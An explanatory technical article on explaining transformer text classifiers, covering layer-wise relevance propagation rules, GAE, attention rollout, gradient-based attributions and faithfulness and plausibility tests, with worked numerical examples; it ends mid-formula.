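# Layer-wise relevance propagation, GAE and MGAE for explaining transformer classifiers

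## Transformer classifiers, token attributions and how they are tested

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the score the network gave to one class and passes this score backwards, layer by layer, until every part of the input has a share of it. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, two years before the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Transformers contain operations that the original LRP rules did not cover. Some researchers have since written new rules for these operations, while others use the model's attention maps and gradients instead. When applied to a text classifier (a model that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews), all these methods give each word or word fragment a number for how much it contributed to the decision.

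LRP is a family of methods that share the backward pass and differ in the rule they apply at each type of layer. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presented GAE, which other papers call GenAtt or TransMM. MGAE is another name for Mask-LRP, which Song and colleagues published in 2024. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses both names in its comparison of explainers.

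### From a review to a logit

Suppose a BERT-type classifier has to label the review "not a bad film" as positive or negative. BERT is a transformer that its developers trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and anyone can fine-tune it on labelled examples of a particular task. The smaller of the two versions in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 110 million parameters, and it represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The design is old for the field but still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) covers it as a way to get class probabilities from a single forward pass.

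BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. Here each word is one token. BERT then adds a special [CLS] token at the start and a separator at the end, which makes six positions. At each position it sums three learned vectors (embeddings), one for the token, one for the position, and one for the sentence the token belongs to. The sentence vector matters only when the text is a pair of sentences. In explanation methods, "the input" usually means these summed vectors, because a derivative can be taken with respect to a vector but not a word.

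The vectors then go through the first layer, which begins with attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define one attention head as

$$\text{head}(X)=A\,V,\qquad A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad Q=XW^Q,\; K=XW^K,\; V=XW^V .$$

$X$ has one row per position. The three learned matrices turn each row into a query, a key and a value, each with $d_k = 64$ numbers in the smaller version of BERT. An attention score is the dot product of the query at one position and the key at another. The head divides all scores by $\sqrt{64}=8$ because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would otherwise push the softmax into regions where its gradient is almost zero. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, which gives each row positive weights that add up to 1.

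Suppose that in one head the [CLS] row has the scores 2, 0, 2 and 1 for "not", "a", "bad" and "film" (ignoring the two special tokens). The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 18.5, gives the weights 0.40, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15. The head's output at the [CLS] position is the sum of the four value vectors, each scaled by its weight. Twelve heads do this in parallel with different matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix to produce 768 numbers.

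Next comes the residual connection: the layer adds the attention output to the vector that went in, so the old content of a position survives next to the new. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) follows. For a vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over its 768 coordinates, it computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant against division by zero. The second half of the layer is the feed-forward block, $\text{FFN}(x)=g(xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$, which widens each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function $g$ and narrows it again. In the original transformer $g$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero; BERT uses a smoother relative of it. The block works on each position separately, so attention is the only place where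 information moves from one token to another. A second residual connection and a second LayerNorm close the layer, and eleven more layers of the same build follow.

After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the [CLS] vector $C$. It multiplies $C$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per class to get the logits, the raw scores of the classes. If the logits are 1.3 for positive and −0.9 for negative, a final softmax turns them into a probability of 0.90 for positive. Explainers mostly work on the logit, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others and barely changes once it is close to 1.

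*The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites work by Behrendt and colleagues which found that [CLS] is a poor bottleneck for classification, because its vector drops useful information held in the other tokens and the middle layers. But the bottleneck is convenient for explaining the prediction, because whatever affected the logit must have passed through this one vector. Chefer and colleagues therefore read their token scores from the [CLS] row of a relevance map.

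### What a token attribution is

A token attribution assigns each input token a number for how much it contributed to one output score. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) defines it as a function of a model, a class and a single text, so changing any of these can change the attribution. For example, the same token can have a high attribution for the class "positive" and a strongly negative one for "negative". An attribution for one text implies little about attributions for another, and it doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

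A token attribution is only a list of numbers, one per token. In "not a bad film", the praise comes from the combination of "not" and "bad", but the attribution has to divide it among four numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) concede in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that their work does not address interactions between input features, and the same limitation applies to every method that returns one number per token.

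### Explainers built on gradients

The plain gradient is the oldest of the explainers that researchers compare with LRP and its relatives. It takes the derivative of the logit $f$ with respect to each of the 768 coordinates of a token's embedding $x_i$ and reduces these derivatives to one number, such as the length of the gradient vector. This number measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in the embedding.

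Sensitivity differs from contribution. In a linear model $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$ the gradient is the weight $w_i$, while the amount that feature $i$ adds to the output is $w_i x_i$. Gradient×Input carries this product over to neural networks. For token embeddings, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give it as

$$R(x_i)=x_i^\top\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

that is, the product of value and derivative, summed over the token's coordinates. One backward pass yields the scores of all tokens at once.

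Both methods look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input, and there the function may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input and a single ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so the plain gradient and Gradient×Input both assign the input a score of 0, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a sentiment classifier when a review contains so much praise that a small change to any one word doesn't change the score.

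Integrated Gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With the baseline 0 and the input 2, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is $2\times0.5=1$, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline. This property is called completeness. Ali and colleagues treat it as another name for conservation, the requirement that the attributions sum to the network's output, but the two agree only if the baseline's score is zero. In LRP, conservation must hold at every layer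 as well as for the network as a whole.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points. With five points on the path above, two have a derivative of 1 and three have a derivative of 0, so the attribution is 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model that was more strongly non-linear. Running time grows in proportion to the number of points. They advise users to check that the attributions add up as they should.

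The method's weakness is that its attributions depend on the baseline. Starting the same calculation at $x'=0.5$ gives an attribution of 0.5, and starting at $x'=1$ gives 0. All of these answers are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different starting point. For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they admit that no actual text has this input. They also recommend checking that the model's score for the baseline is close to zero. If the all-zero input had a positive logit of 0.8, the attributions for "not a bad film" would add up to $1.3-0.8=0.5$, leaving more than half of the logit unexplained.

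Completeness also does not determine how to split the total among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, whereas the Shapley-Shubik method from economics gives each input one half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". They prove, however, that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists several further proofs that single out the straight path, which Integrated Gradients uses, but notes that each proof fixes the class of permitted methods in advance. The theorems therefore make Integrated Gradients a sensible reference point, but they cannot show that its scores are the true contributions.

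### Attention weights and attention rollout

The attention matrix $A$ already contains a row of weights from [CLS] to every token, and these might serve as token attributions with no extra computation. In the head above, "not" and "bad" each received a weight of 0.40.

But a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Suppose "not" and "bad" both have a weight of 0.40, and their value vectors have components 3 and −1 in the direction that affects the positive logit. Then "not" contributes $0.40\times3=1.2$ and "bad" contributes $0.40\times(-1)=-0.4$. The weights also leave out the residual connections and the feed-forward blocks. And from the second layer on, the position labelled "bad" also contains information from other tokens, so a weight of 0.40 on that position in layer 12 doesn't apply to the word "bad" alone.

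Attention rollout deals with the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention matrices of a layer over its heads, add the identity matrix to stand for the residual connection, rescale, and multiply the results over all layers:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad \text{Rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)} .$$

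A two-layer model with only [CLS] and one word shows the effect. In layer 1, the averaged attention rows are (0.6, 0.4) for [CLS] and (0.2, 0.8) for the word. In layer 2, the [CLS] row is (0.2, 0.8). Adding the identity matrix and halving gives (0.8, 0.2), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4), respectively. The rollout weight from [CLS] to the word is then $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.9=0.48$, compared with a raw weight of 0.8 in the last layer.

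To see whether this helps, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and compared attention with a simple removal test: replace one token at a time by an "unknown" token and record the change in the probability of the correct class. In the last layer the rank correlation with this test was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. That is a large gain, on a small model and a task where a single word usually decides the answer. On a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, they had only gradients to compare with, and the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2 over 100 sentences. The improvement there is too small to mean much. (Nor are gradients a gold standard, given what happens on flat stretches.)

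Rollout also does not depend on the class being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates what reaches [CLS] regardless of which logit is highest, so "not a bad film" gets the same map for positive as for negative. Its values are never negative, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, and explicitly not of how the hidden vectors evolve. GAE keeps the multiplication over layers and uses gradients to make the result depend on the class.

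### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model actually used, or by its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people would point to. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If a hate-speech filter reacted to the name of a minority but the explainer highlighted the insult next to it, a moderator would find the highlight convincing and never learn about the bias.

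Plausibility is easy to measure if someone pays annotators, but faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a record of the model's "true" reasons to compare with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. These rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ between tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

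Most of the indirect tests are perturbation tests, which remove the tokens that the explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes. To produce a deletion curve, the tester masks tokens one at a time, from most to least important, and plots the model's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. The table gives invented probabilities of "positive" for "not a bad film" under two rankings.

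| Tokens masked | Ranking A: not, bad, film, a | Ranking B: film, a, bad, not |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| all 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the curve | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Each step covers a quarter of the sentence, so the area for ranking A is $0.25\times\big(\tfrac{0.90+0.50}{2}+0.15+0.55+0.52\big)=0.48$. Ranking A scores better, as it should, but its curve does not fall steadily. Removing "not" leaves "a bad film", so the probability drops to 0.15, then rises to 0.55 once "bad" is removed too.

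An insertion curve instead starts from a fully masked text and puts tokens back, most important first, and here a large area under the curve is good. With ranking A, the score is 0.35 for "not" alone, 0.85 for "not bad" and 0.89 for "not bad film", which gives an area of 0.70. Ali and colleagues both add and remove tokens in their experiments. Testers can also remove the least important tokens first, and a good ranking then keeps the score high for as long as possible.

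Atanasova and colleagues mask 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100% of the tokens in every text of a test set, measure the classifier's performance at each level, and call the area under the resulting curve AUC-TP. Their formula plots the loss in performance, so a larger area would be better. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for benchmarking explainers, instead lists lower AUC-TP values as better, which fits a plot of the performance itself.

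Leave-one-out scores measure how much the probability falls when a single token is masked, as in the removal test for rollout. They are themselves attributions, and researchers often use them to evaluate methods that need less computation. In the example, masking "not" lowers the probability by 0.75. If masking only "bad" lowers it from 0.90 to 0.30, "bad" scores 0.60, and "film" and "a" score 0.02 and 0.01. The four scores add up to 1.38, although masking the entire review lowers the probability by only 0.40, because leave-one-out counts the interaction between "not" and "bad" twice.

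Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a chosen set of tokens, the rationale $r$, in place of a full ranking. They became standard through the benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*. With $m(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the rationale, and sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale remains. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For the rationale "not", "bad" the values are $0.90-0.55=0.35$ and $0.90-0.85=0.05$. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. Dhaini and colleagues use "soft" versions, which blank out random parts of each token's vector according to the token's importance, because they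 find that removing whole tokens gives inaccurate results. Among several other objections to perturbation tests is that text with missing tokens is unlike anything the model saw in training.

Plausibility tests compare the explanation with a human rationale, the words that annotators marked as the reason for the label. Suppose they marked "not" and "bad", and an explainer ranks the tokens "not", "film", "bad", "a". Several measures are in use:

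- Token F1 needs a cut-off. With the top two tokens, the explainer has one hit out of two chosen and one out of two wanted, so precision, recall and their harmonic mean F1 are all 0.5. Mihaila sets the cut-off to the average length of the human rationales, which is 3 tokens for film reviews and 9 for hate speech.
- IOU-F1 is more lenient about boundaries. It accepts a marked span as a match if its overlap with a human span is more than half of their union. "A bad" would pass for "not a bad", with two tokens out of three.
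- AUROC does without a cut-off. It is the chance that a token from the human rationale outranks a token from outside it, here three pairs out of four, or 0.75.
- AUPRC and average precision also score the whole ranking, with more weight on the top. Average precision takes the precision at each hit, here 1 and 2/3, and averages to 0.83.

Human rationales vary between annotators, however. DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 between annotators for the film reviews in their benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In Mihaila's test data, a similar coefficient is 0.84 for short film reviews but only 0.46 for hate speech. A middling score on hate speech may therefore mean that the explainer is failing, or that its attributions differ from one annotator's rationale but would match another's.

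Treating human rationales as the gold standard for an explainer raises a deeper problem. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* found that they do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A model can also reach the right label through words that no annotator would mark, in which case a faithful explanation will look implausible. Mihaila nevertheless considers agreement with people the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, partly because of the problems with perturbation. The comparison of GAE and MGAE reports only measures of agreement with people.

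## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score

LRP starts by assigning the whole logit to the output neuron as its relevance. It then works back through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues developed the procedure for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The final shares belong to pixels in an image classifier and to the coordinates of the token embeddings in a text classifier, where a token's attribution is the sum over its coordinates.

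Suppose neuron $j$ receives the outputs $a_i$ of the neurons below it through weights $w_{ij}$. Each input contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$. The neuron adds up these contributions and a bias $b_j$ to get $z_j$, and then applies a non-linear function such as the ReLU. If the neuron has relevance $R_j$, the basic formula for input $i$ is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

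An input that supplied half of $z_j$ gets half of $R_j$, and its total relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the neurons it feeds. Conservation requires that the shares of each neuron add up to what the neuron had, $\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j$. Summing this over all neurons of a layer gives

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j=\sum_i R_i=\dots=\sum_d R_d ,$$

where the last sum runs over the input. Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints, so the formula above is only one member of the family.

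The non-linear function doesn't appear in the formula. It determines the neuron's output and therefore how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above, but not how LRP divides that relevance among the neuron's inputs. LRP does require the neuron to compute a function of a sum in which each term depends on only one input. The linear layers of a transformer have this form, but attention and LayerNorm don't, so they need their own rules.

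### Four rules on one network

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases. For the input $(1,2)$ it computes

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)=4,\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(3x_1-x_2)=1,\qquad f=h_1+2h_2=6 .$$

In the upper layer, $h_1$ contributes 4 to the output and $h_2$ contributes 2, so these are their relevances. The rules differ in how they divide the 4 and the 2 between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

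The basic formula is called LRP-0. At $h_1$ both inputs contribute 2, so each gets 2. At $h_2$ the contributions are 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so $x_1$ gets $\frac{3}{1}\times2=6$ and $x_2$ gets $\frac{-2}{1}\times2=-4$. The totals are $(8,-2)$.

At $h_2$, a relevance of 2 has turned into 6 and −4 because the two contributions nearly cancel. If they had been 100 and −99, the same relevance of 2 would have become 200 and −198, and the shares grow without limit as the sum approaches zero. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

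$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ in the lower layer only, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get $\frac{2}{5}\times4=1.6$ from $h_1$, and 3 and −2 respectively from $h_2$. The totals are $(4.6,-0.4)$, which sum to 4.2, so the stabiliser has absorbed 1.8. It absorbed a fifth of the relevance of $h_1$ and half that of $h_2$, whose contributions had opposite signs. Users normally choose a much smaller ε, so little relevance is lost. According to Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, this rule works well for language, while other rules suit the convolutional layers of image models better.

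The γ-rule dampens the cancellation without losing relevance. It gives extra weight to positive contributions, for which $z^+$ stands:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}\big(z_{i'j}+\gamma z_{i'j}^+\big)}\,R_j .$$

With $\gamma=1$, positive contributions count double. Nothing changes at $h_1$, because both contributions are positive. At $h_2$ the contributions become 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so $x_1$ gets 3 and $x_2$ gets −1. The totals are $(5,1)$, so $x_2$ now has positive relevance.

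The αβ-rule splits the positive and negative contributions into separate pools, which also removes the risk of a denominator near zero through cancellation:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before the β term and require $\alpha+\beta=1$, which only reverses the sign of β. A user can set α and β to control how much negative evidence counts. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the relevance of $h_2$ splits into 4 and −2. The formula works only when there are contributions of both signs. $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so $\alpha=2$ would turn its relevance of 4 into 8 unless the implementation makes an exception.

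The most common setting, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, is the positive-only rule, or $z^+$-rule. It ignores negative contributions, so all the relevance of $h_2$ goes to $x_1$, and the totals are $(4,2)$. The γ-rule equals LRP-0 when $\gamma=0$ and approaches this result as γ grows.

| Rule in the lower layer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 4.6 | −0.4 | 4.2 |
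| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Positive-only rule | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Real networks have biases, which also receive a share of the relevance. If $h_1$ had a bias of 1, its value would be 5 and the output 7. Under LRP-0, the inputs would still get 2 each from $h_1$, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. With a bias of −1, $h_1$ would have a relevance of 3, but its inputs would get 4 in total. In general, the inputs of neuron $j$ receive $R_j(1-b_j/z_j)$. Bach and colleagues suggest that users can spread the difference over the inputs if they want an exact total. Arras and colleagues point out that the token attributions sum to the logit only if every bias is zero, so as a test they set all biases to zero, run LRP and check whether the sum matches.

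### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

For the network above, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $1\times2+2\times3=8$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $1\times1+2\times(-1)=-1$. Multiplying these by the inputs 1 and 2 gives $(8,-2)$, the same result as LRP-0. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed in 2016 that the two methods give the same result for every ReLU network.

The proof goes down the network one layer at a time and shows that each neuron's relevance is its output times the derivative of $f$ with respect to that output. At the top this is trivial, since the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for the neurons $j$ of some layer, so $R_j=h_j\,\partial f/\partial h_j$. If neuron $j$ is active, the ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, $h_j=z_j$, and therefore $R_j/z_j=\partial f/\partial h_j$. If it is inactive, its output,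 its relevance and its local derivative are all zero, and it drops out of both calculations. For an input $i$ of this layer, LRP-0 then gives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}R_j=a_i\sum_{j\ \text{active}}w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}=a_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i},$$

where the last step is the chain rule. Repeating it down to the input gives Gradient×Input. Since LRP-0 conserves relevance when there are no biases, Gradient×Input must sum to the logit in such a network as well. With biases the attributions still agree, as long as $z_j$ in the denominator includes the bias, but they no longer sum to the logit.

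The equality depends on the ReLU. BERT uses GELU instead. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08. LRP-0 multiplies by the ratio of output to input, which is 0.84, while the gradient method multiplies by the slope, so the two methods give different attributions.

The proof also shows how to compute the other rules. Write each relevance as $R_i=a_ic_i$. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, $c_i$ is the ordinary derivative. For a rule that replaces the weight $w_{ij}$ by some $\rho_{ij}$ and divides by $D_j$, the same algebra gives

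$$c_i=\sum_j\left(\rho_{ij}\,\frac{h_j}{D_j}\right)c_j .$$

This is the chain rule with the bracket in place of the local derivative. Under the γ-rule with $\gamma=1$, the local derivatives of $h_2$ change from 3 and −1 to $6\times\frac14=1.5$ and $-1\times\frac14=-0.25$, while those of $h_1$ remain 2 and 1. The backward pass gives $2\times1+1.5\times2=5$ for $x_1$ and $1\times1-0.25\times2=0.5$ for $x_2$. Multiplying by the inputs gives $(5,1)$, as before. A programmer can therefore run LRP with any deep-learning library's automatic differentiation by changing a few local derivatives and multiplying by the input at the end. Arras and colleagues prove this for the transformer versions of LRP and describe the method as a modified Gradient×Input.

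### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far fix numerical problems, but there is little reason to think any one of them is right. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) admit that the choice between rules had been mainly heuristic, and try to derive rules from a mathematical principle.

Their starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde x$ by a straight line. If the function is zero at $\tilde x$, a so-called root point, the expansion spreads the whole value of the function over the inputs:

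$$f(x)\approx\sum_i\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

Each first-order term of the Taylor expansion gives the relevance of one input. A suitable root point is hard to find for a whole network, and a linear approximation of the whole network is poor. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time.

In the example, $h_2$ has a relevance of 2, which is twice its value. If we hold this factor fixed, its relevance as a function of the inputs is $2\,\text{ReLU}(3x_1-x_2)$. The root points lie on the line $x_2=3x_1$, so each has the form $(r,3r)$. The slopes are 6 and −2 where the ReLU is active, so $x_1$ gets $6(1-r)$ and $x_2$ gets $-2(2-3r)=6r-4$. These amounts sum to 2 for any $r$, but how the relevance is divided between the inputs depends on $r$.

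| Rule | Root point for $h_2$ | Distance from $(1,2)$ | Relevance from $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (6, −4) |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | (3, −1) |
| Positive-only rule | (0.67, 2) | 0.33 | (2, 0) |
| $w^2$-rule | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.32 | (1.8, 0.2) |

The positive-only rule keeps $x_2$, which has a negative weight, and lowers $x_1$ until the neuron switches off. The $w^2$-rule takes the nearest root point, which amounts to dividing relevance in proportion to the squared weights. (For the whole network it gives $(5,1)$, the same as the γ-rule, but only by coincidence.)

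Montavon and colleagues prove that the positive-only rule conserves relevance and never produces a negative value in networks with one hidden layer, no positive biases, and no negative inputs. For deeper networks, they assume that the relevance arriving from the layer above behaves like the output of another such network. Layers that follow a ReLU receive no negative inputs, but the outputs of LayerNorm in BERT can be negative, so the proof doesn't apply to transformers.

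Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to the theory itself. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point is in the same linear region as the input, where the same slopes apply. The rules don't ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network with three layers, and each of the four rules they tried placed some root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. Restricting the biases doesn't help either. With a bias of −1, the output at the origin is zero, but the gradient there is also zero, so an expansion from the origin explains none of the output.

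They also prove that the theory hardly constrains the explanation. If the root points do not move when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times $(x-\tilde x)$, which is closely related to Gradient×Input. If they do move, their movement affects the relevance of the layers below, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. For example, setting $r=5$ in the formula for $h_2$ gives $(-24,26)$. We would reject that point because it is far from the input and outside the region where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are plausible, but neither reason comes from the Taylor expansion. Deep Taylor decomposition is useful for seeing what a rule assumes, but I would not treat it as evidence that the rule is right.

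### What conservation leaves open

Three of the four answers for the example network sum to 6, but they differ even on whether $x_2$ counts for or against the output. Conservation therefore isn't enough to identify a correct explanation. Bach and colleagues note in the original paper that a decomposition that satisfies the constraint is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Montavon and colleagues give two absurd examples that conserve relevance, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that assigns it all to the first pixel. For the example network, these would be $(3,3)$ and $(6,0)$.

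Removing inputs from the example network doesn't settle the choice between the rules either, because each rule matches the result for only one input. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 2, a drop of 4, which is what the positive-only rule gives $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output to 8, which matches the −2 of LRP-0. The rules each match only one input because the inputs interact through $h_2$, which makes the order of removal matter. Removing $x_2$ first and then $x_1$ gives contributions of $(8,-2)$, and the reverse order gives $(4,2)$. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley-Shubik method does, gives $(6,0)$, the same numbers as the absurd first-pixel rule. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(8,-2)$, because the slopes are constant from the origin to the input.

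Conservation is still useful for checking the arithmetic. If the attributions for a logit of 1.3 sum to 0.4, biases, a stabiliser or a programming error must account for the missing 0.9.

### Noise, stability and the choice of rule

*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by LRP developers Samek, Arras and colleagues, requires relevance to be conserved, to depend on both the input and the model's use of it, and to have a meaningful sign. The positive-only rule falls short of the sign requirement because it can never mark an input as evidence against the class. The paper adds that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation or of the axioms it should satisfy.

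Samek and colleagues' main argument for moving away from LRP-0 is that it inherits the faults of the gradient. In a deep ReLU network, the slopes can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients, which makes attributions based on them noisy. They also attribute spurious negative relevance to the distant reference point. This account fits the example, where moving the root point for $h_2$ from the origin to a point 0.71 away from the input reduces the negative share from −4 to −1. But some negative relevance is correct. In the example, $x_2$ lowers the output, so a rule that removes the minus sign removes correct information along with any noise.

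A second argument is empirical. LRP needs no sampling and takes about one backward pass, and its attributions have done well in perturbation tests on image networks and transformers. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, cite this record but write that the reasons for it are still not understood well enough. Because LRP's rules give such different attributions, good test results support only the combination of rule, model and task that researchers tested, not LRP in general.

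Positive-only rules are known to produce maps that depend little on the class being explained. In the example, the rule always splits the relevance of $h_1$ equally and gives all the relevance of $h_2$ to $x_1$. The share of $x_1$ must therefore lie between 50% and 100% for any class, provided that both hidden neurons have positive relevance. Each further layer averages the shares again and narrows the range. Sixt and colleagues showed in 2020 that the resulting maps quickly converge to a single pattern, which stays the same even when random numbers replace the last layer's weights. In their later study, Sixt and Landgraf found that the positive-only maps for a correct and an incorrect answer looked alike in a model that answers questions about pictures.

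Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) produced maps that changed with the class by using the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers of image networks and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers above. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the structure of convolutional networks, which mix little information between distant parts of an image. Attention can mix information between distant tokens in every layer, so the same combination of rules may not work for a transformer.

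### Bounds on averaged attributions

Binder and colleagues also study stability. Users sometimes compute attributions for many slightly altered copies of an input, for example with added noise or shifted colours, and average them. The study examines how many copies they need before the average stops changing much.

Binder and colleagues write LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, just as the chain rule multiplies matrices of derivatives. Each column contains the shares into which a rule divides one neuron's relevance, and these shares sum to 1. The column for $h_2$ is $(3,-2)$ under LRP-0 and $(1,0)$ under the positive-only rule. If no matrix has a negative entry, every entry of their product lies between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. For gradients, the corresponding bound grows with the product of the weight norms of all layers.

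A narrow range means that fewer copies are enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, the average of $m$ attributions lies within

$$t=(z_u-z_l)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

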